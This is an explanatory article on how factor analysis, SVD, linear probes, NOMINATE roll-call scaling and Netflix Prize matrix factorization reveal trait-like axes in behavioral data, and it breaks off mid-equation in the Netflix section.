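# Why human traits emerge as dominant axes in models trained to predict behavior

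## How a table of choices is reduced to a few axes

Predictive models of behavior are statistical models and neural networks fitted to records of past choices to predict later ones. The records may be votes in a legislature, star ratings of films, likes on a social network or ordinary written text. Researchers who look inside these models often find that people, or the words they use, fall along a line that resembles a familiar human trait such as political ideology, personality, gender or age. The models were trained only to predict the next vote, rating or word, without labels for these traits.

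Much of the explanation is arithmetic, and psychologists began working it out more than a century ago. In 1904 Charles Spearman observed that schoolchildren who did well in one subject tended to do well in quite different ones, and proposed that a single general ability explained the pattern. In the 1930s Louis Thurstone extended the method, factor analysis, to several hidden factors. Recommender systems now use closely related methods, and researchers apply them to the internals of language models.

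### Short lists in place of a large table

The table has one row per person and one column per item they could choose. A cell might hold +1 for a yes and −1 for a no, or a number of stars. With 1,000 people and 500 items, the table has 500,000 cells. Matrix factorization approximates it with a few numbers per person and a few per item. If each gets two numbers, that makes 3,000 numbers in total. The predicted value of a cell is the person's first number times the item's first number, plus the person's second number times the item's second number. This is written M ≈ UV, where M is the table, U has a row for each person, and V has a column for each item. Each position in these lists of numbers is an axis along which people differ by degree.

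Singular value decomposition (SVD) factors any table into axes ordered by size. It writes the table exactly as a sum of layers, one per axis, each with a number called its singular value. The squares of the singular values add up to the sum of the squares of all the cells, so each axis accounts for a definite share of that total. Keeping only the first few layers gives a truncated SVD. In 1936, Carl Eckart and Gale Young published the result that no other factorization with the same number of axes has a smaller sum of squared errors over the cells. The lecture slides *Singular value decomposition* state the result in this form.

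Principal components come from the same calculation, described geometrically. Each person is a point in a space with one dimension per issue, and the cloud of points is shifted so that its average lies at zero. The first principal component is the direction in which the cloud is most stretched. Each later component is the most stretched direction at right angles to all the earlier ones. The variance explained by a component is its share of the total spread. Without the shift, if nearly everyone approves of nearly everything, the first axis mostly reflects that shared approval and reveals little about how people differ.

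In real data, the first axis can explain much more of the variation than any other and still leave most of it unexplained. *Predicting complex user behavior from CDR based social networks* (2019) reports a principal component analysis of 6,048 features drawn from phone records, in which the first component explained 20% of the variation and the first thirty together explained 42%.

Real tables also have missing cells, since nobody rates every film, and ordinary SVD is not defined for such tables. Engineers therefore fit the short lists to the known cells alone, with a penalty on large numbers to keep the model from memorizing those cells. They then use the lists to fill in the missing cells, which makes the factorization a predictive model.

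### Four voters and four issues

A table small enough to solve by hand shows where the axes come from.

| Voter | Issue 1 | Issue 2 | Issue 3 | Issue 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| B | +1 | +1 | +1 | −1 |
| C | −1 | −1 | −1 | +1 |
| D | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |

Each of the 16 cells has a squared value of 1, so the table's total squared variation is 16. Because every column averages zero, SVD and principal component analysis give the same answer.

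A and B vote in favor of issues 1, 2 and 3, and C and D vote against them. On issue 4, A and C vote in favor and B and D vote against. If a vote in favor counts as 1 and a vote against as −1, multiplying each voter's votes on issues 1 and 4 and adding the products gives 1 − 1 − 1 + 1 = 0. Knowing someone's vote on issue 1 therefore doesn't help predict their vote on issue 4.

The first axis gives A and B a score of +1 and C and D a score of −1, with a weight of 1 on each of the first three issues and 0 on the fourth. Multiplying scores by weights reproduces the first three columns exactly and predicts 0, halfway between yes and no, for every entry in the fourth. This axis accounts for 12 of the 16 units, or 75%. The second axis gives A and C a score of +1 and B and D a score of −1, with all its weight on issue 4, and accounts for the remaining 4 units. The singular values are the square roots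 of 12 and 4, about 3.46 and 2. No third axis is needed because these two reproduce the whole table.

Suppose the model may keep only one number per voter. With the first axis, it predicts three issues perfectly and the fourth at chance, for an average of 14 correct votes out of 16. With the second, it predicts issue 4 perfectly and the other three at chance, for an average of 10. Minimizing squared error selects the first axis, whatever the issues are about. If issues 1 to 3 concerned taxes, welfare and unions, an observer would call that axis ideology, but the calculation depends only on those three columns dividing the voters the same way. This begins to explain why broad traits tend to produce large axes.

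### The rotation problem

On these two axes, the four voters are at the corners of a square. The axes can be replaced with two new ones, the sum of a voter's old scores and the first score minus the second. On the sum axis, A is at 2, D is at −2, and B and C are at 0. On the difference axis, B is at 2, C is at −2, and A and D are at 0. If issues 1 to 3 have weights of ½ and ½ on the new axes, and issue 4 has weights of ½ and −½, every vote comes out as before. For example, B's vote on issue 4 is 0 × ½ + 2 × (−½) = −1.

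The predictions are the same, but the axes would naturally be interpreted differently. One axis now runs from the voter who says yes to everything to the voter who says no to everything, and an observer might well call it agreeableness. The axes' shares have also changed, from 12 and 4 units to 8 and 8.

This freedom is general. For any invertible matrix R, UV = (UR)(R⁻¹V), because R and its inverse cancel. *Statistical Neuroscience in the Single Trial Limit* (Williams and Linderman, 2021) gives this identity and the name statisticians use for it, the rotation problem. The usual penalty on large numbers does not remove the problem. *Recommendations with Sparse Comparison Data* (2025) shows that, in a recommender, a penalty term can rule out stretching the axes, but rotating them leaves the penalty unchanged. According to *Bayesian group latent factor analysis with structured sparsity* (2014),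 rotation is irrelevant to prediction but becomes an unavoidable problem when someone interprets the individual factors.

The fitting determines only the plane in which the voters lie. SVD then chooses axes within that plane, starting with the one that accounts for the largest share of the table and keeping each at right angles to the others. If no two singular values are equal, this rule gives a unique set of axes, except for which end of each counts as positive. *Sparse and Orthogonal Low-rank Collective Matrix Factorization (solrCMF)* (2024) adds that with noisy data, the axes can also be unstable when singular values are nearly equal. In the four-voter table, the shares differ, at 12 and 4, so the axes are fixed. With two issues of each kind, both shares would be 8, and SVD's rule would not favor any orientation.

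Even when an axis is unique, someone has to name it by looking at who scores at each end or which issues carry the most weight. Statisticians have argued over how much such names are worth since Spearman objected to rotating factors at all. Rohe and Zeng (2020), in *Vintage Factor Analysis with Varimax Performs Statistical Inference*, recount the standard objection, which T. W. Anderson and Herman Rubin formalized in 1956. If the hidden factors follow bell curves, every rotation fits the data equally well, so there is no basis for calling any one of them real. Rohe and Zeng reply that the bell curve is a special case. Rotating independent factors of any other shape changes their distribution, and when most people score near zero and a few score very high or low, a common procedure called Varimax can recover the original axes. The reply is strong, but it assumes that the factors are independent,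 and human traits such as age and political outlook often are not.

A few large axes do not necessarily imply a few real causes. *Why Are Big Data Matrices Approximately Low Rank?* (Udell and Townsend, 2017) proves that if each cell depends smoothly on hidden properties of its row and column, however many there are, a few axes can approximate every cell to within a fixed error. The number of axes required grows only with the logarithm of the table's size. The paper calls this bad news for people who look for meaning in such structure, such as those who explain film preferences after the fact by a handful of genres. An axis may still be meaningful, but good compression is weak evidence that it reflects a trait, and naming it after one requires outside support, such as agreement with a questionnaire or with a person's known party. Individual scores also call for some caution. *Perspectives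 on Latent Factor Indeterminacy and its Implications for Data Representation* (Peeters, 2026) reports that in the classical factor model, these scores stay partly undetermined even after the rotation is fixed, unless the table has very many columns.

### The same tools inside a neural network

An embedding is the list of numbers by which a model represents a word, a person or a text. In the factorized voting table, a voter's two scores are that voter's embedding. A language model stores a much longer list for each word or word fragment in its vocabulary, and training adjusts those numbers until the model predicts text well. Directions among embeddings can correspond to recognizable contrasts. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) traces much of the interest in the subject to a 2013 finding that the embedding of "queen" is close to that of "king"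 plus a fixed step from male to female words.

Activations are the numbers a neural network computes while processing a particular input. A word's activations depend on the words around it, unlike its stored embedding, which is the same in every sentence. A large language model passes text through a stack of layers, and at each layer it computes a list of numbers, often thousands long, for every position in the text. A researcher can record one such list for each of 10,000 texts, arrange the lists in a table with one row per text, and compute the table's principal components exactly as with votes.

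Unlike principal components, a linear probe uses labels. It is a simple regression that predicts a label from a model's activations. The researcher collects activations for inputs with known labels, finds a weight for each activation so that the weighted sum matches the label as closely as possible, and tests the result on new inputs. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) introduced the term. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes a typical case from 2024, in which Bürger and colleagues ran true and false statements through Llama-3-8B, a small open model. Their classifier used activations from the twelfth layer, after some preprocessing, and told true statements from false ones with 94% accuracy.

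A successful probe shows that information is present. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) stresses that the model may not use that information, since activations can carry leftovers from earlier processing that no later layer touches. A flexible enough probe can also find patterns in noise, so the standard check is to train a second probe on randomly assigned labels and see how much better the real one does. A failed probe doesn't prove that the information is absent, because the researcher may have chosen the wrong label. Lee and colleagues cite a network that Neel Nanda and colleagues studied in 2023, which had learned from records of moves in the board game Othello. Probes for whether a square held a black or a white piece reached only 62 to 75% accuracy, while probes for whether the piece belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent reached 99%.

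Many studies report the performance of probes and other classifiers as an AUC ("area under the curve"). This is the chance that the classifier scores a random positive case above a random negative one, so random guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect classifier gets 1. Suppose a probe for smoking gives three smokers scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and two nonsmokers 0.5 and 0.1. It ranks the smoker higher in five of the six smoker-nonsmoker pairs, so its AUC is 0.83. AUC is useful for rare traits. If 5% of people smoke, a classifier that calls everyone a nonsmoker is 95% accurate but has an AUC of 0.5.

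### Dominant axes and decodable traits

A trait can be decodable from a model without being one of its dominant axes. A dominant axis accounts for more of the variation than almost any other, and an analyst finds it without using labels for the trait. A trait is decodable if a researcher who has labels for it can predict it from the model's internal numbers.

Suppose a town votes on 100 ballot questions. Residents divide by their view of taxes on 60 of them, by which side of the river they live on for 30, and by whether they have children at school for 9. The last question is a ban on smoking in cafés, and smokers vote no while everyone else votes yes. Each division splits the town in half, independently of the others, so the four axes account for 60, 30, 9 and 1% of the variation. Smoking is perfectly decodable from the votes, because a regression trained on a list of known smokers will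 put all its weight on the café question and reach an AUC of 1. But smoking is far from a dominant axis. A model that keeps only three numbers per resident discards it, and a probe on those numbers would do no better than guessing. In a real, noisy table, an analyst examining the largest axes would never find it.

Even when a network computes two things equally well, one can explain much more of the variance in its representations than the other. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, trained a small network on strings of 32 binary digits to give two answers: the value of one particular digit, which was easy, and whether the sum of four others was odd, which was harder. The network gave both answers perfectly on new strings. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) reports that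 in the layer just before the output, the easy answer explained over 50% of the variance and the hard one about 5%. The first two principal components sorted the strings by the easy answer alone. Training the network on the hard task first reduced the difference but did not eliminate it.

In a table of votes, the size of an axis is exactly the squared error a model would add by leaving it out. In a network's activations, the size also reflects how simple the axis was to compute and how early the network learned it, and a small axis can account for half of the model's output.

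## Roll-call votes in the US Congress

Congress's recorded votes, or roll calls, since 1789 form a table like the one for the four voters, with members as rows and roll calls as columns. In the early 1980s the political scientists Keith Poole and Howard Rosenthal began fitting a statistical model called NOMINATE ("nominal three-step estimation") to this table. Its only input is who voted yea or nay on each roll call. It has no information about members' parties or the subjects of bills, yet it arranges members along a line that most observers would recognize as running from liberal to conservative.

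### The spatial model of voting

NOMINATE rests on the spatial model of voting, which represents policies as points in a space. Each legislator has an ideal point, the policy he or she likes best, and prefers policies closer to it. Each roll call has two points, one for the policy that follows if the yeas win and one for the policy that follows if the nays win. The legislator tends to vote for the nearer one. In one dimension, the point halfway between the two outcomes is the cutting point. Legislators on one side of it should vote yea and those on the other side nay. In two dimensions, the cutting point becomes a cutting line.

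If every legislator followed this rule exactly in one dimension, listing them from left to right would put all the yeas on one side and all the nays on the other in each roll call. Poole's *NOMINATE*, a short history of the method, describes an early program, Edith, that searched for the ordering with the fewest exceptions. Edith counted every exception equally. Rosenthal objected that if Ted Kennedy, a leading liberal, voted with the conservative Jesse Helms, it should count as a bigger error than the same vote by a moderate.

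NOMINATE meets the objection by attaching a probability to each vote. Poole and Rosenthal (1990), in *Patterns of Congressional Voting*, give a legislator at distance d from an outcome a utility of

u = β × exp(−d²/8)

plus a random error that stands for everything the model leaves out. Utility is highest when the outcome sits on the ideal point and falls away in a bell curve. The number β sets how much distance matters relative to the error, and the 8 is an arbitrary choice of scale. With the error distribution they chose, the probability of a yea is

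P(yea) = exp(u for yea) / [exp(u for yea) + exp(u for nay)]

In this example, the scale runs from −1 (most liberal) to +1 (most conservative), and a tax cut has its yea outcome at 0.5 and its nay outcome at −0.3. The cutting point is therefore 0.1. The results for four legislators, with β set to 15 for illustration, are as follows.

| Ideal point | Distance to yea | Distance to nay | Utility of yea | Utility of nay | Chance of voting yea |
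|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.3 | 1.1 | 14.83 | 12.89 | 87% |
| 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 14.93 | 14.34 | 64% |
| 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 14.70 | 14.70 | 50% |
| −0.5 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 13.24 | 14.93 | 16% |

The legislator at 0.3 has a 36% probability of voting nay, and the one at 0.8 has a 13% probability. The program searches for the positions that make the whole voting record most probable, so an unexpected vote far from the cutting point affects the estimates more than one close to it.

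The bell curve also flattens at long distances. In Poole and Rosenthal's example, Kennedy might see little difference between a proposal at Helms's ideal point and one at the ideal point of John Warner, a less conservative Republican, while Helms might see a very large difference.

### From votes to positions

The positions of legislators and outcomes are unknown, so Poole and Rosenthal start with a guess. They compute how often each pair of legislators voted the same way, turn those agreement rates into distances, and extract the main axes with a calculation closely related to principal component analysis. The program then keeps the legislators' positions fixed and finds the yea and nay points for each roll call that make the recorded votes most probable. Next it keeps those points fixed and finds the position for each legislator that best accounts for their votes. Finally, it adjusts β.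 It repeats these steps until the positions correlate above 0.99 with those from the previous round.

Poole and Rosenthal placed 9,759 members of the House, 1,714 senators and 70,234 roll calls from the years 1789 to 1985. Placing them in two dimensions takes 303,882 numbers, fitted to about 10.4 million individual votes. They left out roll calls on which the losing side had less than 2.5% of the vote.

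A single left-right score describes some members poorly. Dennis Kucinich, an Ohio Democrat in the 105th House (1997–98), was strongly pro-labor but voted with the Republicans against abortion. Edith ranked him the third most liberal of 438 members. NOMINATE gave him a center-left score of −0.35 and correctly classified 75.6% of his votes, compared with 88.1% for the whole House. Poole prefers the center-left placement but considers neither entirely satisfactory. He also points out that NOMINATE would place a legislator who voted by coin flip near the center. A score near the center can therefore indicate either a steady moderate or someone whose votes have little to do with left and right.

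The current version, DW-NOMINATE (for "dynamic, weighted"), lets members' positions change over their careers, but only in a straight line. Because many members serve in several Congresses, this restriction links the scale of each Congress to the next and allows comparisons across decades. The Voteview project at the University of California, Los Angeles, publishes the scores, and researchers have used them as labels for linear probes of language models.

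### How well one axis predicts

Guessing that every legislator votes with the majority correctly predicts 66.7% of House votes and 66.1% of Senate votes over the first 99 Congresses. Poole and Rosenthal found that assigning each legislator one fixed number raises accuracy to about 80%, which removes roughly two-fifths of the errors. A second number adds about three percentage points. A third would have added one point in the Senate but required 77,479 more parameters.

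The small gain from adding the second axis could understate how well it predicts votes, since votes that both axes could predict count toward the first. Poole and Rosenthal therefore tested each axis by itself, using the cutting point that gave the fewest errors on each roll call. In the House, the first axis classified 84.3% of votes correctly. The second classified 70.8%, barely better than guessing that every member voted with the majority. The first axis did better in all 99 Houses.

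Members' positions are also stable over time. Poole and Rosenthal concluded that individual movement since the Second World War had been "virtually non-existent" and that Congress changes when new members replace old ones. Saunders, in *Watch Congress Evolve in Two and a Half Minutes*, cautions that some of this stability comes from DW-NOMINATE itself, which allows members' positions to change only smoothly. A version of the scores that lets positions change freely from one Congress to the next shows real shifts.

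This criticism does not apply to some of the 1990 evidence. Poole and Rosenthal also scaled each of the 99 Congresses separately, without linking a member's scores across Congresses. Among members who served in two consecutive Congresses, the correlation between scores in the first and the second fell below 0.8 only four times after the Civil War. A legislator's rank among colleagues therefore comes largely from the votes, even if the model assumes that legislators' positions move in a straight line over their careers.

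The scores can also be used to forecast votes. Poole and Rosenthal estimated senators' positions from 1985 votes alone and applied them to the 1987 vote on Robert Bork's nomination to the Supreme Court. Using senators' early announcements to locate the cutting point roughly, the model predicted a defeat by 59 to 41. The actual vote was 58 to 42 against Bork, and the model was right about 93 of the 100 senators. Most of the errors involved senators close to the cutting point, as the theory predicts. Because the model takes the location of each question as given, it could not have predicted that Bork's nomination would split the Senate while that of Antonin Scalia, perhaps equally conservative, would pass without opposition.

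### The civil rights axis and its fading

In *X-Politics*, McCarty, Poole and Rosenthal report that a second dimension was important in two periods, roughly 1829–1851 and 1937–1970, and tie both to race. In the mid-20th century, many Southern Democrats supported their party's economic programs and opposed voting rights for Black Americans, while some conservative Republicans opposed those programs and supported voting rights. A single left-right ordering of members cannot reproduce the votes on both issues.

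Political scientists measure the difference this makes with the proportional reduction in error, which is the number of minority votes minus the model's errors, divided by the number of minority votes. A score of 0 means the model does no better than guessing that everyone votes with the majority, and 1 means it makes no mistakes. The Senate passed the Open Housing Act of 1968 by 71 to 20, so guessing "yea" for everyone gives 20 errors. The two-dimensional model made 3, for a reduction of 17/20, or 0.85. On civil rights votes in several Houses of this period, the first axis alone scored close to zero. Five times, adding the second axis raised the score by more than 0.5.

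The axis faded after Congress passed the civil rights laws of the 1960s. McCarty and colleagues argue that later disputes over race, such as those over welfare and subsidized housing, were largely about redistribution and so divided members along the existing left–right line. Southern Democrats also changed, and Poole and Rosenthal point to the growing number of registered Black voters in their districts as a reason. Conservative Republicans eventually took many of these Democrats' seats.

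Votes on slavery had followed a similar course, with more disruption. In the late 1830s and early 1840s, the model needed a second axis to fit them. Around 1850, as the Whig party was breaking up, it stopped fitting them well. From 1853–54, when a quarter of House roll calls concerned slavery, these votes lined up on the first axis and probably defined it. As in the four-voter table, the first axis has always captured the division that recurs across the most votes, so the label "liberal–conservative" covers economic policy in one century and slavery in another.

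### Recent Congresses

The share of votes that one axis classifies correctly has risen for decades. Poole and Rosenthal report 78.0% for the House in 1957–58 and 84.1% in 1981–82. Poole reports 88.1% for 1997–98, and McCarty and colleagues report about 93% for the Congress that began in 2007. *Issue-Specific Polarization and Cohesion in a Multi-Party Legislature* (2026) notes that one-dimensional scores are now standard in research on Congress.

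In the 118th House (2023–24), every Democrat was to the left of every Republican. *Euclidean Ideal Point Estimation From Roll-Call Data via Distance-Based Bipartite Network Models* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) fitted a widely used Bayesian relative of NOMINATE to 1,225 roll calls from that House. Members' scores had a standard deviation of 0.75 on the first axis and 0.18 on the second, so the first had about 17 times as much variance.

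The distance between the parties has grown too. CNS Maryland's *Congress disagreeing on funding isn't new* (2025) put the gap between the average Senate Democrat and the average Senate Republican at over 0.9 points in October 2025. The Senate gap was already wide in 1879, at 0.75, according to Voteview data compiled by Lewis in *Polarization in Congress* (2026). Roll Call's *2025 sets new mark for partisanship on Capitol Hill* (2026) reports that a majority of Democrats opposed a majority of Republicans on 85.3% of roll calls in 2025, breaking the record of 74.6% set in 2023.

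### Ideology, party or agenda

Poole meant the first axis to measure ideology. He adopted the political scientist Philip Converse's idea that political opinions come in bundles, so that a politician's view on the minimum wage predicts their views on many seemingly unrelated issues. A small number of underlying beliefs would then generate all their specific positions.

The votes can also be interpreted another way. Poole and Rosenthal point out that rotating the two axes by 45 degrees changes no predictions, which is the rotation problem again. One rotated axis separates liberals from conservatives within each party, and the other runs from strong loyalty to one party, through weak loyalty to either, to strong loyalty to the other. They found both interpretations useful and saw no need to choose. Nearly all the variation now lies on one line, so rotation cannot separate ideology from party.

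*Polarization and Ideology* (Aldrich, Montgomery and Sparks, 2014) collects the evidence that parties account for much of the pattern in roll-call votes. Frances Lee found that many Senate votes with no apparent ideological content, such as those on distributing federal money, still fit the first axis well if they divide the parties. Lee attributes this to "teamsmanship", in which members back their side because it is their side. Jenkins found that the stable, low-dimensional pattern disappeared in the Confederate Congress, which had no strong parties. Other researchers have reported similar results for state legislatures without strong two-party systems. Poole and Rosenthal's results also support the role of parties, since their model fits worst around 1820 and 1850, when a party was collapsing.

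Party loyalty alone can't explain the whole axis. If members only followed their leaders, all Democrats would share one position and all Republicans another. But members keep a consistent order within their own party over many years, which Aldrich and colleagues accept as a sign that something besides party influences their votes. It may be personal belief or the wishes of their voters. Researchers can't distinguish these explanations using roll calls, and Aldrich and colleagues deliberately leave the question open.

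Using scores computed from votes to explain votes also risks circularity. Members with extreme scores are more loyal to their parties, but frequent party-line voting helps produce an extreme score. *Estimating Consensus Ideal Points Using Multi-Source Data* (2026) checks this by replacing NOMINATE with positions estimated from several kinds of data. Moderates were still less loyal, so the relationship is not purely a product of the scoring.

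Another explanation is that party leaders and committees decide which questions reach the floor. A majority party has good reason to block questions that split its own members. In the four-voter table, if a leader refused to schedule issue 4, the second axis would disappear, even though the voters would still disagree about that issue.

Poole and Rosenthal tested a simple version of this idea, that a single axis dominates because the agenda covers few topics. They sorted House votes by topic, measured how concentrated the agenda was in each Congress, and checked whether a second axis helped explain votes more when topics were more varied. They found no meaningful relationship. The test is weak, though, because Congress can vote on every topic from farming to defense and still take up each only in a form that sets one party against the other. Measuring the variety of topics would not detect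 this selection.

### Do more dimensions lie underneath?

One old way to look for hidden dimensions is to split the votes by policy area. In 1973 Aage Clausen argued that Congress had five separate dimensions: government management, social welfare, agriculture, civil liberties, and foreign and defense policy. Poole and Rosenthal sorted the 1,540 roll calls of the 1977–78 House into four policy areas, estimated legislators' positions separately for each area, and compared the distances between pairs of legislators. Pairs who were far apart in one area were usually far apart in the others. The distances in the three domestic areas correlated at about 0.9 with one another, and those in foreign and defense policy correlated at 0.7 to 0.8 with the rest.

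Aldrich and colleagues cite later work by Crespin and Rohde and by Roberts, Smith and Haptonstahl that found substantially more dimensions within specific issue areas, and work by Norton that found more in votes on gender. Hurwitz, Moiles and Rohde also found several dimensions in votes on agricultural spending, where party pressure is probably weaker. The two sets of studies largely agree on agriculture, since it was also the category that NOMINATE fitted worst from the 1960s onward.

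*The Issue-Adjusted Ideal Point Model* (2012) gives each lawmaker one general position and lets it shift by issue. This lets the model correctly predict votes that a single fixed position gets wrong. Such models are consistent with a dominant first axis, and they recover smaller axes that it leaves out.

Koford raised a more basic objection in 1989, that one axis can fit well even when there are really several. In response, Poole and Rosenthal calculated that if legislators and bills were spread evenly over a two-dimensional disc and everyone voted without error, one axis would still classify 78.9% of votes correctly, almost the 80% they had observed. But even their two-dimensional model classifies only 83.5% of real votes correctly, so voting does contain errors. With that amount of error and two equally important dimensions, one axis would classify only 69.4% correctly, about ten points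 below the observed figure.

That answer assumes legislators spread out in a single even cloud. Aldrich and colleagues tested what happens when legislators form two clusters. They ran 3,600 simulations of legislatures with 101 members, whose preferences varied independently on 1 to 20 dimensions. The members belonged to two parties, whose average positions differed on one to four of those dimensions. Each legislature voted on 525 randomly generated proposals, and a standard version of NOMINATE then estimated the members' positions from the votes.

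With no gap between the parties, one axis fitted well only when the true number of dimensions was small, as it should. With a gap of three standard deviations or more, one axis fitted about as well as it does in the real Senate, whether the true number was one, seven or fifteen. The researchers estimate that a gap of three or four matches the Senate of 1959–60, perhaps the least polarized since the Second World War.

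To see why, suppose preferences within a party have a variance of 1 on each of fifteen dimensions, and the party averages are four standard deviations apart on four of them. The variance along the direction between the two averages (the party direction) is then about 17, compared with 1 along each of the other fourteen. The party direction accounts for 55% of the total variance and the others for about 3% each, so most bills that touch several questions will divide the chamber roughly along the party direction. The effect is weaker when the parties differ on only one dimension, and some of those simulations showed a noticeably poorer one-axis fit.

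Aldrich and colleagues propose scaling each party by itself, which removes the gap. In the simulations, this recovered roughly the right number of dimensions. In Senate votes from 1945 to 2010, the two parties appear to become steadily more one-dimensional when scaled together, but not when scaled separately. If anything, the separate scalings need slightly more dimensions in recent Senates.

This is good evidence that polarization accounts for much of the apparent simplification, but weaker evidence about how many dimensions there are. The simulations assume that questions dividing a party come up at random, although party leaders have good reason to keep such questions from coming to a vote. They also hold the spread of opinion within each party constant as the parties move apart, whereas McCarty and colleagues describe Democrats as becoming more alike in their views after the 1960s. When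 members' views are more alike, random error makes up a larger share of their remaining disagreement, so one axis would fit worse within the party even if members differed on only one dimension.

The number of axes that appear important also depends on the choice of model. Lee, Kim and colleagues fitted the 118th House with another model, in which the chance of a yea falls with the straight-line distance between a legislator and a bill. It predicted votes about as well as the conventional model, but its second axis had a standard deviation of 0.69 instead of 0.18. That axis separated the House Freedom Caucus from other Republicans and the progressive "Squad" from other Democrats. The conventional model had placed both factions at the far ends of its main axis.

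Aldrich and colleagues accept the practical claim for NOMINATE, that one or two numbers predict a great deal of voting. They deny that this shows how many independent opinions the members hold.

### The horseshoe effect

An analyst can also make the opposite mistake and find a second axis where only one dimension exists. For example, five legislators might sit on a line and vote four times, with one cutting point in each gap between neighbors.

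| Legislator | Vote 1 | Vote 2 | Vote 3 | Vote 4 | First axis | Second axis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1.95 | 0.87 |
| B | +1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1.20 | −0.33 |
| C | +1 | +1 | −1 | −1 | 0 | −1.08 |
| D | +1 | +1 | +1 | −1 | 1.20 | −0.33 |
| E | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | 1.95 | 0.87 |

These legislators differ only in their position along the line. A model with cutting points can reproduce all twenty votes using one number per legislator. In principal component analysis, however, the first axis explains 65% of the variation and the second explains 18%. Legislators at both extremes score high on the second axis and the centrist scores lowest, so plotting the two axes gives a horseshoe-shaped curve. Someone who didn't know how the table was made might name the second axis "extremism".

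The curve comes from the way the analysis measures distance. Moving from A to B changes vote 1, and moving from B to C changes vote 2. Each vote is a separate dimension, so every step is at right angles to the one before. A and E disagree four times as often as A and B, but they are only twice as far apart. The line has to bend to fit these distances, and the bend appears as an extra axis.

Diaconis, Goel and Holmes (2008), prompted by votes in the 2005 House, worked out the general case in *Horseshoes in multidimensional scaling and local kernel methods*. Using 669 roll calls, they measured the distance between any two of 401 representatives as roughly the share of votes on which the two disagreed. Such distances are most reliable for members who vote alike, so they shrank the large ones by replacing each distance d with 1 − exp(−d). They then used multidimensional scaling to find the axes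 that best reproduced the new distances. EMBL's *Horseshoes in multi-dimensional scaling* demonstrates the same effect by capping large distances for points on a line.

Diaconis and colleagues proved that when legislators are spaced evenly along a line, the first axis approximately follows a sine curve that rises from one end of the line to the other. The second follows a cosine curve that takes one value at both ends and the opposite value in the middle. Plotting the two axes against each other produces a horseshoe.

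The actual House votes produced two horseshoes, one for each party. Diaconis and colleagues explain this with a model that places each party on its own line, with the two lines far apart. In this model, the first axis divides the parties, and the next two order the members within them. The model predicts one large axis followed by two small, nearly equal ones, which matches the sizes in the data (0.132, 0.0076 and 0.0063).

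The order within parties mostly agreed with ratings by Americans for Democratic Action, a liberal group that scores members on 20 selected votes a year. Among the exceptions were the Republicans Mary Bono and Gil Gutknecht. Each took the liberal side on three of the 20 votes, never on the same one, so their ratings were identical, but their ranks in the scaling were 248 and 373. The scaling was based on who voted with whom, so it could place two members far apart even when the group rated them equally liberal.

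A curved second axis can also reflect real behavior. Sometimes the far left and the far right both vote against a compromise, for opposite reasons. When Lee, Kim and colleagues simulated such coalitions, the conventional model stretched legislators along a pronounced second axis. *ℓ₀-Regularized Item Response Theory Model for Robust Ideal Point Estimation* (2025) addresses a related problem, protest votes that can displace a legislator's estimated position, and applies its remedy to the House from 2019 to 2022.

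An analyst can tell which case applies by checking the voting record. In the five-legislator table, A and E have the same score on the second axis but disagree on every vote. If the extremes were allied against the center, they would be on the same side in some roll calls.

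## Film ratings in the Netflix Prize

The first axis in Congress can be checked against members' known parties, but the Netflix Prize data allowed no similar check. In October 2006 Netflix, then a company that rented DVDs by mail, offered $1 million to the first team that could predict its customers' film ratings 10% more accurately than its own system, Cinematch. It released more than 100 million dated ratings, from one to five stars, that about 480,000 customers had given to 17,770 films. Academic Torrents' *Netflix Prize Data Set* lists each film's title and release year but identifies customers only by number.

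Teams had to predict about 3 million further ratings that Netflix had withheld. They were scored by root mean squared error (RMSE), the square root of the average squared error, which gives a typical error in stars. Cinematch scored 0.9514, so the target was 0.8563. Koren (2009) points out in *The BellKor Solution to the Netflix Grand Prize* that about 99% of the possible customer-film ratings were missing.

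### Predicting a rating

Yehuda Koren, Robert Bell and Chris Volinsky belonged to the team that led the contest for much of its run and, after mergers with rivals, won it in 2009. Koren, Bell and Volinsky (2009), in *Matrix Factorization Techniques for Recommender Systems*, set out the model behind most of their entries. It predicts the rating that user u gives to film i as a sum of four parts:

predicted rating = μ + b_i + b_u + q_i · p_u

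Here μ is the average of all ratings. The film bias b_i is the amount by which the film's ratings tend to exceed or fall short of that average, and the user bias b_u does the same for a generous or harsh rater. The last part is the matrix factorization. The dot product of the film's short list of numbers, q_i, and the user's, p_u, is the same sum of products as for voters and issues. (X later applied the same equation to ratings of notes about posts.)

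Koren and colleagues give the example of a user called Joe rating the film *Titanic*. The average rating is 3.7 stars, *Titanic* is rated 0.5 above the average film, and Joe rates 0.3 lower than the average user, so the prediction from biases alone is 3.7 + 0.5 − 0.3 = 3.9 stars. We can add a factor term with invented numbers. Suppose *Titanic* has the list (0.6, −0.4) and Joe has (−0.5, 0.25). The dot product is 0.6 × (−0.5) + (−0.4) × 0.25 = −0.4, which lowers the prediction to 3.5 because the film doesn't quite suit Joe's taste.

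Nobody supplies the biases or the lists. Training finds them by minimizing the regularized squared error, summed over the known ratings r:

Σ (r − μ − b_i − b_u − q_i · p_u)² + λ (|q_i|² + |p_u|² + b_i² + b_u²)

The first term is the squared error of each prediction. The second is the usual penalty on large numbers, with its strength set by λ. Without the penalty, the model could fit a customer who had rated only three films almost perfectly by giving that customer extreme numbers, but it would then predict the customer's rating of a fourth film badly. The team chose the value of λ that worked best on ratings left out of training.

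A common way to minimize this sum is stochastic gradient descent, which Simon Funk, another contestant, popularized for the task. The program goes through the known ratings one at a time. For each it computes the error e, the actual rating minus the prediction, and adjusts both lists slightly:

q_i ← q_i + γ (e p_u − λ q_i)

p_u ← p_u + γ (e q_i − λ p_u)

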